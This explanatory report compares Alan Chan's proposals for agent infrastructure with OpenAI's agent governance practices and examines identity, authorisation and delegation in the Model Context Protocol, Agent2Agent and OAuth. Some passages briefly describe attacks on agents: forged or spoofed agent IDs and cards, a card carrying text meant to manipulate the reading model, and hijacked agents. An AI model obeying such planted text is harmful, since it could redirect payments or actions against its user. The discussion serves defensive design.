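# Alan Chan's agent infrastructure agenda, industry agent protocols and governance practices

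## Chan's agent infrastructure and OpenAI's governance practices

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in the world, such as buying goods online or making phone calls, with limited human direction. A chatbot leaves its user to act on its answers, while an agent told to book a holiday deals with the airline, the hotel and the bank itself. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and any website, person or other agent it deals with is a counterparty. Many people can run the same agent at once, and each running copy, with its own user, history and tools, is an agent instance. Instances of the same agent can behave quite differently, because their users give them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them.

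Those who interact with an instance of an AI agent often know very little about who sent it, what it can do, or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and various co-authors have argued that society should build shared technical systems, which they call agent infrastructure, to supply this information and handle what goes wrong. OpenAI published an earlier, short version of one part of the idea in December 2023, and OpenAI and Chan and his co-authors have cited each other's work from the start.

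### OpenAI's seven practices

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, OpenAI's white paper of December 2023, began with a problem of blame. They imagine a user, nowhere near Japan, who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer of the underlying model could have made it more reliable. The deployer, meaning the company that builds a product on the model and runs it, could have required approval for purchases. The user could have kept the power to buy, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can point at the others. So the authors want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, and they want agreed practices against which to judge who fell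 short. They propose seven:

1. Test whether the agent suits the task.
2. Limit what it may do, and require human approval for weighty actions.
3. Give it sensible default behaviours, such as not spending the user's money unasked.
4. Make its actions and reasoning legible to the user.
5. Monitor it automatically with a second AI system.
6. Make its actions attributable to a user.
7. Keep the ability to switch it off.

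Attributability is meant to deter harms that cannot be prevented at the level of the user or the deployer. A criminal who runs an agent to scam strangers will not supervise it to protect them, but may be deterred if the scam is likely to be traced back to its author. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each agent instance a unique identifier, like a business registration, with information on its user and others who are accountable. In a footnote, they add that the identifier could include the model behind the agent, any certifications, and the datacentre and chip it runs on, so that someone could find the agent and stop it. They note in another footnote that if an agent has a bank account, the authorities can already use it to reach the agent's principal.

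Identification would stay optional in ordinary use to preserve anonymity in many circumstances, since a universal identifier would also make surveillance easier. In high-stakes interactions, such as those involving private data or financial transactions, a counterparty could demand the identifier before the interaction begins, to make sure that a human will be accountable for the result.

The authors discuss the scheme in less than a page, but they acknowledge its weaknesses. Bad actors would have strong reasons to spoof the identifier, as they do with identity checks in finance. The scheme also assumes that the victim interacts with the agent. Someone harmed by an exploit that an agent helped a hacker write never had a chance to ask the agent for anything, and the authors say only that other approaches to accountability may be necessary in such cases. They also leave open how anyone would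 verify an agent's identity in practice, and ask whether certificate authorities, which vouch for websites, could be adapted to do it.

### Chan's papers of 2024 and 2025

In OpenAI's paper, Shavit and colleagues twice list *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, which Chan and others had published earlier in 2023. Following it, they use the term "agentic AI systems" to treat agency as a matter of degree. They do not cite it in their passage on identifiers.

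*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), published in January 2024, a month after OpenAI's paper, set out three ways for outsiders to learn who uses agents and where, why and how they use them. These were agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could show merely that some agent was involved, or it could single out one instance. It could also come with an "agent card" describing the underlying system, the instance and the people behind it. (Google's Agent2Agent protocol later used the same name for something different, a file in which an agent advertises its skills.) Chan and colleagues thank Yonadav Shavit for comments and cite OpenAI's paper, though again not where they discuss identifiers. Given this contact and the short time between the papers, it is unclear from the texts who thought of the identifier first.

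In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (June 2024) write that they build on the "preliminary discussion of IDs" in OpenAI's paper and in *Visibility into AI Agents*. Much of what they add concerns spoofing. They reason that a counterparty can rely on an ID only if it arrives unaltered, comes from its claimed author, and belongs to the particular instance the counterparty is dealing with, and if the author deserves trust. An attacker can tamper with an ID in transit, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Existing techniques offer some defence against each attack: encrypted web traffic, digital signatures, and standards that bind a statement of origin to a piece of content.

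Chan and his coauthors set aside whether the author deserves trust and whether the information is correct. These are large questions to leave out, because even a verifiable ID can link to an outdated description. As an example, they note that as of April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that describes the system.

The paper's claims about the benefits of IDs are also modest. In one scenario, a user starts an agent that creates several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, and sets each of them to making scam calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID along with the call. Because each ID links to the parent's ID, the police can trace any call back to the original agent and its user. But the police could also trace internet addresses, so the paper concludes that IDs would save time here but might not make anything newly possible.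 A scammer who runs the agents on private hardware can avoid the scheme unless the telephone company refuses service to agents without an ID. The paper ends by recommending only limited experiments. For example, a payment service might slow down requests from agents without IDs but still accept them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first released in January 2025 and revised that June, made IDs part of a much wider programme. The paper is linked to OpenAI's white paper by contributors as well as citations. Two of its senior authors, Seth Lazar and Gillian Hadfield, had commented on the white paper, and Steven Adler, who had helped write the white paper, commented on Chan's.

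### Changing the road instead of the driver

The 2025 paper defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they interact with people, services and other agents. A system-level intervention, by contrast, changes the AI system itself, for example by training it to follow instructions. By analogy with road traffic, driver training is a system-level intervention, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras are infrastructure, which works regardless of who is driving. The definition excludes the memory and cloud computing that an agent needs to run. It also excludes laws and regulation, though infrastructure may help to apply them.

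The distinction matters because some problems cannot be solved inside the agent. Even good training does not assure a counterparty that a human will be held to account when a user orders an agent to do something illegal. In *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, a podcast interview of November 2024, Chan told Daniel Filan that interventions on agents are useful and probably necessary, and that he wants infrastructure as a further layer in case they fail. They could fail because competition leads companies to skip them, or because good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

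In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a short talk to alignment researchers, Chan explained why this further layer might work. An agent trying to scam someone has to act on the internet, and if everyone refuses to deal with it, it has no effect on the world. The argument is sound for scams, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's attributability, because software can break into a computer without the owner's agreement. Chan also calls enforcement an open question and suggests that websites could use their existing anti-bot tools against agents without a valid ID.

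Filan extended the traffic analogy, noting that brighter road markings help drivers who mean well, while speed bumps restrain everyone and licence plates let the police find offenders afterwards. Chan agreed that identification works even when an agent is bad, since other agents can refuse to deal with it, whereas better information about the situation only helps an agent that is disposed to obey the rules. He thought the closest equivalent to a speed bump was a rate limit, which caps how many requests a service accepts in a given time.

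The 2025 paper groups nine kinds of infrastructure under three functions. Attribution ties actions and information to agents, users or others, interaction shapes how agents deal with counterparties, and response detects and remedies harm. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) takes these three functions as its theoretical foundation. Chan and colleagues remark that some of OpenAI's practices relate to the nine kinds of infrastructure, but they do not specify which, so the matches in the last column come from comparing their 2025 paper with OpenAI's.

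| Function | Kind | What it does | Closest OpenAI practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Authenticates a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions | Attributability |
| Attribution | Certification | Makes, checks and revokes claims about an agent | Attributability, in a footnote |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify an instance and carry information about it | Attributability |
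| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from other traffic | None |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Flag when an agent needs intervention and let someone step in | Human approval; automatic monitoring |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Provides rules and systems for messages between agents | None |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements between agents, for example by escrow | None |
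| Response | Incident reporting | Collects and handles reports of harm from people and agents | None, though OpenAI's paper touches on it |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo an agent's actions | None, though OpenAI's paper touches on it |

### How attributability became three things

OpenAI's identifier singled out the instance, named the user and listed the certifications. Chan's 2025 paper assigns each of these functions to a separate mechanism.

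Identity binding means authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. This does not require publishing the name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when needed, as internet providers do for criminal investigations, or the counterparty could learn only that the agent is linked to a real person. That person does not have to be the user. An employer, a manager who reviews the agent's work or an insurer might carry part of the responsibility, and Chan and colleagues note that current login systems have no comparable way to authenticate these parties. They also warn that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that binding will not suit every use of agents.

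Certification covers claims about an agent's properties, such as which tools it can reach, how much autonomy its user has authorised, and whether it deletes sensitive information after use. A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and the paper cites evidence that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Some properties may be impossible to certify. For instance, Chan and his co-authors doubt that anyone can yet put useful bounds on the likelihood that an agent will ever break a safety rule.

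At minimum, an agent ID is a unique identifier for an instance, and it may also hold certificates or a link to a bound identity.

The division partly addresses the worry about surveillance, because a counterparty can ask for one piece of information without getting the rest. A discussion forum might ask only which instance is posting, so it can block that instance, while a bank might ask for a legal name. Chan told Filan that he looks for measures that people can scale up or down with the evidence. Someone who expects little trouble from agents can accept an identifier with no user information. If agents often misbehave, society can add the user's identity and a list of the agent's tools. A switch that lets one actor shut down any agent by its ID fails this test, he said, because governments might misuse it and it would be hard to remove.

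The internet already has ways to tie software to people. The most important is OAuth, a standard that lets a user give software limited access to an online service without sharing a password. For example, when someone lets a scheduling app read their online calendar, the calendar service asks for their consent and then issues the app a token. The app sends the token with each request, and the user can cancel it later. Chan and colleagues accept that this already gives some attribution, because a service can trace an agent's actions to the user account it logged in through, although that account may be pseudonymous.

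Each token belongs to only one service. If an agent spams a forum and then places false orders in a shop, each business sees a different token and cannot tell from it that the same agent visited the other. If the agent passes part of the job to sub-agents, their tokens do not point back to the parent either, a gap that later token designs for delegation try to close. The authors also say that such tokens do not apply to interactions between two agents. The ID paper adds that a service can revoke a misbehaving agent's token, but the agent can still move on to another service.

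### What the two lists leave out

Apart from attribution, Chan's infrastructure and OpenAI's practices overlap mostly in oversight. OpenAI's paper lists human approval and automatic monitoring as separate practices, and they correspond roughly to the two parts of Chan's oversight layer, an interface through which someone can intervene and a system that detects problems. Chan's version is broader in one respect, because an employer or a counterparty may intervene as well as the user.

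Legibility is not listed separately among the nine kinds of agent infrastructure. The most similar proposal is the activity log in *Visibility into AI Agents*. Shavit and colleagues want a ledger of actions so that users can catch their own agent's mistakes, while Chan and colleagues want deployers and service providers to keep records that investigators, researchers and regulators can also use.

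Interruptibility is also missing from the nine, but IDs and agent channels would both help people interrupt agents. An agent channel is a separate route by which agents reach a service. The service could close it during an incident without cutting off human customers. OpenAI's paper asks whether deployers and the owners of computer chips should track agent IDs so that they know what to turn off.

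Two of OpenAI's practices have no counterpart in Chan's scheme. Setting default behaviours changes the agent itself, so it is a system-level intervention and falls outside Chan's definition of agent infrastructure. Testing suitability is about deciding whether to use an agent at all, though a certificate could include the results.

Chan's agent channels, inter-agent communication and commitment devices have no equivalent in OpenAI's white paper. Incident reporting and rollbacks appear only in passing. The white paper raises the question of how outsiders can tell a user that an agent is causing harm, and says that actions that can be reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse. The difference follows from whom each paper addresses. OpenAI's practices are mainly for developers, deployers and users. In the cheesecake example, the airline could have prevented the loss, yet attributability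 is almost the only practice that gives it anything to do. Chan starts from the position of third parties such as the airline, and from the systems that airlines, banks and other people's agents would have to share.

### Adoption, interoperability and lock-in

Sharing also creates difficulties, and Chan and colleagues discuss three that affect most kinds of infrastructure. The first is adoption. A company can add an oversight layer by itself, but a communication protocol is useless until others use it, which favours companies that already have large networks. Chan and colleagues give the example of Google, which introduced Agent2Agent with a number of large enterprises as partners. A smaller developer with a better design might never catch up. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan later judged private actors well placed to provide most of what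 agents need.

The second difficulty, a lack of interoperability, is more pressing when private companies provide the infrastructure. One company's ID system might not recognise a rival's IDs or certificates, and a dominant company could profit from that. An agent could be unable to move its reputation from one system to another, just as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google.

The third is lock-in. Once everyone depends on a protocol, its flaws are hard to remove, because whoever leaves first loses traffic and the benefits arrive only after many others have followed. The paper gives the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which the internet's networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. The protocol can't verify these announcements, so any network can claim a route to any other, whether or not the route exists. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to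 block YouTube inside the country accidentally sent out routing information that brought the site down worldwide. A verifiable version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

An agent ID system that spreads quickly before anyone has dealt with spoofing could become just as hard to repair. The ID paper describes the harm to innocent users, who could be accused of what someone else's agent did under a stolen ID and lack the expertise to show that the system was at fault.

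Even with a sound identity system, the airline in the cheesecake case could learn whose agent bought the ticket, and perhaps who had certified the agent, but not whether the user, the deployer or the developer should bear the cost. Chan and colleagues say that identity binding does not resolve how to allocate liability, and they describe infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms. Shavit and colleagues had earlier made no strong recommendations on how to structure accountability either. They thought the answer might vary with the setting. More of the responsibility may fall on the doctor when an agent makes medical diagnoses in a hospital, and on the company when it sells the same agent to the public as an app.

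## What the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent identify

AI companies were building shared infrastructure for agents while Chan and his co-authors were writing about it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. In their 2025 paper, Chan and his co-authors cite MCP under agent channels, as an interaction protocol made for agents, and A2A under inter-agent communication.

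There is no sign that either protocol borrowed from Chan's paper. MCP came out two months before the paper, and its authorisation rules list ten standards they are based on, all from OAuth or from OpenID Connect, a login system built on OAuth. The developers' guides to A2A give practical reasons for its design and do not mention Chan either. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of borrowing. In the July release announcement for the Model Context Protocol (2026), Brendan Irvine-Broque of Cloudflare praised the new version for "making agent infrastructure work like the rest of the web", but the phrase there refers to servers that scale easily, which is closer to the cloud computing that Chan's definition excludes.

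For example, a user might ask an assistant to book a flight to Lisbon. The assistant checks the user's calendar and pays the fare through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and it arranges the booking with the airline's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A). The user receives one ticket, but the card statement shows the fare twice.

### Calling a tool through MCP

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, its clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, in this case the assistant. It creates a separate client for each server. The servers provide the tools, and here one reads the calendar and another makes card payments. The host keeps the full conversation, while each server receives only what it needs and cannot inspect the others. This protects the user's privacy, but it means only the host has a full account of what happened when something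 goes wrong.

To make a payment, the client first requests a list of the payment server's tools, with their descriptions and required inputs. The model picks one, and the client sends a request with the tool's name and inputs, such as the amount and the booking reference. The server makes the payment and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. The server can also reply with a question, such as whether the user accepts the price, and the client then repeats the request with the answer.

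According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a human should always be able to refuse a tool call, and the client should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. These recommendations resemble OpenAI's practice of human approval, but they are not requirements. The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), warns that a server the user has already approved can often change what it does without asking again.

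The payment server also has to know whose card it may charge. Authorisation is optional in MCP, though a payment service could hardly do without it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the following steps for servers reached over the web:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The payment server refuses it and points to an authorisation server, which might be the card company's login service.
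2. The client gives the authorisation server an ID for the assistant's software, preferably the address of a file that describes it.
3. The user's browser opens, and the user logs in and consents.
4. The authorisation server sends back a code, which the client exchanges for a token that is valid only at the payment server.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. The payment server must reject tokens meant for anyone else.

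The token can be traced to the user's account, and the client ID to the assistant's software. Neither has to identify the running instance. An authorisation server could issue a different token to each instance, but MCP does not require it.

### What changed in July 2026

The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, added a check to the exchange of authorisation codes for tokens. A client may deal with many authorisation servers, and a malicious one could try to obtain a code that an honest one issued. When a response names its issuer, the client must now confirm that it is the expected one before sending the code. The protection is incomplete because MCP only recommends that authorisation servers identify themselves in responses. If a server does not, and has never advertised that it would, the client proceeds without the check.

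The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also forbids clients from using credentials from one authorisation server at another. These credentials identify the assistant's software, not the user or the instance. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, judges that the revision's changes to authorisation apply long-established OAuth practice rather than fundamentally new concepts. The changes make it clearer which authority issued a token, but they give an investigator no more information about the agent that used it.

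The revision also removed sessions. A server could previously issue a session ID that the client had to repeat with every later request, which let the server group the requests that came through one connection. Each request is now self-contained, so any copy of the server can answer it. The session ID was not an agent ID in Chan's sense, because it had no meaning at other services and, as the NSA points out, MCP did not define how to tie a session to an identity.

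Each request should instead carry the name and version of the client software, which may be the same for every user of the assistant. A service that needs continuity can create its own label, such as a basket ID, for the model to send back with each call. The revision also standardises the names of optional tracing labels. The release-candidate post for the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes how these labels let operators follow a call from the host through the MCP server to the systems behind it. The labels could connect the whole chain in the flight example if each company passed them on and kept them.

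MCP partly serves as an agent channel. A payment company can close its MCP address in an emergency and leave its website open. Servers must limit the rate of tool calls, which Chan thought was the closest measure to a speed bump. Since July, the tool's name is also sent in a header, so a gateway can block it without reading the rest of the message. But an agent can still use the ordinary website, and Chan and colleagues had warned that channels would do little if few agents used them.

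### Handing a task to the airline's agent

MCP treats the payment service as a tool with fixed inputs. A2A is for dealing with another agent, whose model, memory, tools and plans remain hidden. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, describes the current version, which the project froze on 12 March 2026. Applied to the flight, the exchange would run like this:

1. The assistant fetches the airline's A2A Agent Card from a fixed location on the airline's website. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts messages and the kinds of login it requires.
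2. The assistant authenticates itself. *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial reference page, quotes the specification's rule that servers must authenticate every request according to the requirements on their card. These may include OAuth, an API key or a certificate.
3. The assistant sends a message asking for a seat. The airline's agent opens a task and gives it a task ID, along with a context ID that groups related tasks.
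4. The agent finds a seat and marks the task as needing input. The assistant pays the fare through its MCP payment server and replies with the payment reference.
5. The agent marks the task as completed and returns the ticket.

The payment happens outside A2A, which has no system for settling accounts. Google Cloud and PayPal are working on a separate protocol to authorise payments between shopping agents and merchants' agents.

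The airline learns about the assistant mainly from the login. If the assistant uses the passenger's airline account, the airline can connect the task to that account. If it uses its provider's API key, the login identifies only the provider, and the passenger's name appears only as text in the booking. The exchange doesn't require the assistant to present its own card.

### What a signature on an A2A Agent Card proves

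An attacker who can replace the airline's card can send the assistant to a different address. Ghumare cites a case described by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a false card matches a trusted one except for the address. Version 1.0 therefore specifies exactly how to sign a card and check the signature. The field for signatures had existed since version 0.3.

To sign a card, the airline's software puts it into a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same string of characters. It then signs that string with a private key. The assistant puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one character of the content, the check fails.

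A valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed this exact card, but not that the key belongs to the airline. A signature can include the address of its own public key, so an impostor can sign a false card, supply their own public key and pass the check. The assistant needs some other reason to trust the key, such as a list of keys that it already accepts. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) therefore overstates what a signature does when it describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". In the second part of the guide, published on the same foundation's website, Ghumare explains that signing protects the card's integrity but does not establish the signer's identity.

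Even a genuine card from the airline proves little about the agent that answers. The card describes a service at an address, and the airline may run thousands of instances there or replace the underlying model without changing the card. The provider's name and the agent's skills are both claims by the signer, and the signature is not evidence that the agent performs those skills well or honestly. A card can also contain text designed to manipulate the assistant's model, and signing the card would not make that text safer.

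A signed A2A Agent Card therefore meets only some of the ID paper's requirements for an ID. The signature shows that the card arrived unaltered, and it helps identify the author if the client already knows the key. It doesn't tie the card to an instance, and the client still has to decide what to trust. Chan's 2024 "agent card" differs substantially from A2A's because it was meant to cover the instance too.

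Signing is also voluntary. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that publishers may sign their cards and that clients should verify any signature they find. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to its *Card Signing* documentation.

### Tracing the second payment

A dropped connection can cause the double payment. Suppose the payment server charges the card, but the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must treat the break as a cancellation and should stop work, but the charge has already gone through. Earlier versions allowed the client to resume the broken response. Now it has to send the request again under a new ID, and the server may treat that request as a new payment.

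The NSA observed in May that MCP does not itself ensure that repeating a request has no further effect. A server can label a tool as safe to repeat, and clients are meant to assume that an unlabelled tool is not. However, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project wrote in a March post that these labels are hints rather than enforcement, and that clients vary in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults. Developers who want a payment server to refuse to charge twice for the same booking reference would have to build that check themselves.

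Each party could hold part of the evidence:

| Party | Records it could keep | What they would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's provider | The conversation, the user's approvals, both payment requests and the A2A task ID | Which instance paid, and why it paid again |
| Authorisation server | The user's login and consent, the client ID and the tokens issued | Which account gave access to which software |
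| Payment server | Two requests with different IDs, the token's account, and the client's name and version | Whose account paid twice, but not necessarily which instance asked |
| Airline | One task, its messages, the login used, one ticket and two payments | That both payments were for one booking |

Neither protocol guarantees that these records exist. The NSA found that MCP leaves audit logging to implementers, and that many keep only minimal records or none.

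If the payment server did keep records, it would be easy to trace the charge to a person, because the token leads to an account and a bank will usually know the account holder's legal name. But here the account holder is the victim, and knowing their name would not show whether the assistant, the payment service or the airline made the mistake, which is what the user wants to know.

Tracing the charge to an instance is harder. The user might have started the same booking on a phone and a laptop, so that two instances each paid once. The payment server's records could look much the same as if one instance had paid twice, with two requests from one account and one software name. The assistant's provider could tell the two cases apart, but the user would then be relying on records kept by a party that might owe the refund if its software were at fault. An agent ID of the kind Chan proposes,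 sent with each payment and kept by the payment server, would give the user independent evidence. It would not show whether the retry was a reasonable response to a lost connection.

### Cancelling, reversing and reporting

Cancellation is the closest either protocol comes to Chan's response function, which includes incident reports and rollbacks. An MCP client can cancel a request by closing the response stream, and an optional extension for long-running tasks adds a cancel command. A2A lets a client cancel a task, but once the airline's agent has marked the booking as completed, trying to cancel it produces an error.

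Neither protocol has a general command for undoing a finished action. The payment company could offer a refund tool through MCP, and the user could ask the airline's agent for a refund as a new task, but both would depend on what those companies chose to provide. MCP has a label for destructive tools, but none for whether an action can be undone. The user would probably go to the bank instead. Chan and colleagues mention that banks can already void fraudulent transactions, and they expect agents to increase the demand for such reversals. They also caution that merchants may resist because reversible orders make demand harder to predict, and that users may supervise their agents less if someone else will pay for mistakes.

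Both protocols also lack incident reporting. MCP returns errors to the client so that the model can correct itself and try again. The eight A2A operations that Ghumare lists cover sending messages, following and cancelling tasks, and fetching a fuller version of the agent card. None of these operations sends a report to a developer or regulator, or requires anyone to investigate.

The difficulty of getting everyone to adopt a standard does not explain these gaps. Chan and colleagues point out that rollbacks, unlike communication protocols, are useful even if few companies offer them. Yet the industry has made much more progress on communication protocols, presumably because developers needed them to make their products work.

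### Adoption and competing standards

The growth of both protocols supports Chan's view that existing networks matter. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Salesforce and others joined as founding organisations. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. By August 2026, A2A had more than 150 supporting organisations, and MCP's main software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month.

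The merger eases the worry about incompatible standards, at least for communication between agents. It is not evidence that a better design lost to a better-connected company. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP. Shared governance makes it harder for one company to change either protocol for its own benefit. The protocols remain separate systems, however, and an MCP token does not become an A2A identity.

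Support for A2A also doesn't mean that it is in use. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect to phone assistants this way. But Lumar's *A2A agent card*, documentation from a company that checks whether websites are ready for agents, reports finding no one who could be verifiably identified as publishing a card on the open web, so an assistant looking for an airline's A2A agent today might well not find one.

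Lock-in has not yet prevented large changes. A2A 1.0 broke software written for version 0.3, and the official JavaScript kit took another four months to support the new version. MCP's July revision also broke compatibility, but its maintainers do not want that to become normal. They now promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, and they expect new functions to begin as optional extensions. These policies make the protocol safer to build on, but probably also make a compulsory agent ID harder to introduce later.

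Many websites may never offer an MCP server or an A2A agent. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, a later paper listed on Chan's page, proposes that ordinary websites publish a file stating what agents may do there, much as sites have long used robots.txt to list pages that search engines should leave alone. An airline could use one to allow fare searches but forbid automated purchases. The file would not identify agents, so the airline would still need a separate way to identify or block an agent that ignored it.

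## Schemes for agent identity, authentication and delegation

An airline that wants to block an agent has to decide what to block: everyone who uses the same assistant, the one copy that misbehaved, or the customer who sent it. People use "agent identity" for all of these, and often for the agent's permissions as well. It runs together four questions:

1. Which software is this?
2. Which instance of the software is it?
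3. For whom does it act?
4. What may it do?

Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Heather Flanagan (2026), a consultant on digital identity, observes that a service can identify the software making a request and still have little basis for deciding whether to allow it. Flanagan also notes that a service can establish that an agent has authority without establishing who granted that authority.

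The third question may have several answers at once. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can read everyone's salary because the finance chief can, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them.

### A delegation signed by the user

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect to answer all four questions. Chan co-authored the paper, which builds on his agent IDs, so it is part of his agenda. The extension is meant to let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action.

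The user first logs in to an OpenID provider, a company that vouches for people's accounts, and registers the agent there. An AI company could do the registration in the background whenever someone creates a new assistant. Three tokens then describe the arrangement:

- The provider issues the user's ID token, which is the same as in an everyday login.
- The agent-ID token comes from registering the agent as an OAuth client whose owner holds its secret keys. It can contain just a unique identifier, or also the agent's capabilities, limitations and documentation.
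- The user issues and signs the delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to revoke it.

A service that receives a request checks the user's signature and the expiry time. It also checks that the delegation token refers to a valid user token and a properly issued agent token, and that the permissions cover the requested action. Each reference can be a hash, a short fingerprint of the token's content, so the check fails if an attacker swaps in a different agent's token.

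The token also shows the service the agent's limits, which a prompt or a deployer's private filter would not. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses through a medical portal. The agent logs in with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to use the whole record, and the agent skips a specialist's video. If the agent had presented a token listing this limitation, the portal could have routed the video to a human.

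In this design, users must sign the delegation token themselves instead of just clicking a consent button as in OAuth. They therefore need an app or device that keeps their signing key and shows them clearly what they are agreeing to.

They also have to express the permissions precisely. South and colleagues suggest that a user write something like "work on this project's folders but stay out of the financial ones", that a language model turn this into a formal list of folders, and that the user check the list. Ordinary software would then enforce the list, so even a hijacked agent could not open a forbidden folder. The user's check is the weak point because, as the paper acknowledges, people who see too many permission requests approve them without reading.

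### A budget passed through three agents

Tobin South, the paper's first author, went on to lead the OpenID white paper. According to the white paper, existing tools work well when one agent uses several tools inside one company, but much less well when agents pass jobs to agents outside it.

Suppose a user gives an assistant permission until 6 p.m. to spend up to €500 on a trip to Lisbon. The assistant delegates the local bookings to a travel agency's agent, with a limit of €300 and an expiry time of 5 p.m. That agent delegates the airport transfer to a taxi firm's agent, with a limit of €40 and an expiry time of 4 p.m. When the taxi firm's agent sends a request to a car-booking service, the service should be able to trace the authority back to the user and check that it narrowed at each step.

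The link can break at the first step if the assistant acts as the user, through the user's own browser session or password. The logs of any service it visits will then look as if the user had done everything. South's white paper recommends a token with separate entries for the user and the agent. OAuth already has a field for the agent, called "act", short for actor.

At the next step, the agency's agent might contact the taxi firm with the agency's own key. The taxi firm can then see which agency is asking, but not who the user is or what the original limits were. To preserve that information, the agency's agent could ask an authorisation server to exchange its token for a narrower one. The "act" field can be nested, so the new token could list every agent in the chain. But Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the field captures only the identity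 of each actor. It does not record that the agency's agent had €300 to spend, or whether it was allowed to pass any of it on.

This is harder across companies, because the car-booking service may have no reason to trust the server that issued the first token. According to *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a draft standard by an individual contributor, companies invent their own conventions as a result, and services cannot reliably tell who authorised a request, which agent is presenting it, or whether to trust a chain that began elsewhere.

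Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent restrict a token's permissions without contacting a server. The assistant adds "no more than €300, before 5 p.m." and passes the token on. The next agent can add restrictions but cannot remove that one, because doing so would invalidate the token's cryptographic proof. However, anyone who holds such a token can use it, and a restriction need not identify the agent that added it, so the token may not show which agents passed it on.

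The expiry time is easier to enforce than the budget because any service can check it against the current time. But if the agency's agent shows its €300 token to two hotels and books a €300 room at each, both hotels see a price within the limit, and the user pays €600. Someone has to keep a running total, and the natural candidate is the company that issued the card. The white paper's suggestion of limiting how many times an agent can use a credential also requires a shared count.

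Cancellation is harder to handle. If the user changes their mind at 3 p.m., an authorisation server can refuse to issue more tokens, but a token that an agent narrowed offline may keep working until 4 p.m. The white paper describes revocation for such chains as largely unsolved. It points to the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which companies can use to notify one another of events such as cancellations, but every service in the chain would have to receive those notifications.

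Google's Agent Payments Protocol gives merchants evidence of what the user wanted, whichever agent delivers it, and keeps that evidence separate from the login. The user signs an "Intent Mandate" for the general instruction and a "Cart Mandate" for the particular purchase. The agent may generate the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets conditions the user approved in advance.

### Where the internet standards stand

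The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft, which a working group may adopt. An adopted draft goes through further review before it can become a standard.

The OAuth group's draft on identity chaining is the furthest along of the drafts relevant to the Lisbon example. An agent exchanges its token at its own authorisation server for one that the other company's server will accept. The other company's server then issues a new token that still identifies the original user and client. The IETF (2026) invited final comments by 11 May 2026 and reported strong support and many implementations in its summary for reviewers. The method is for any software, not just agents, and requires the two servers to trust each other. Liu and colleagues' proposal for a fuller record of delegation was still an individual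 draft in June.

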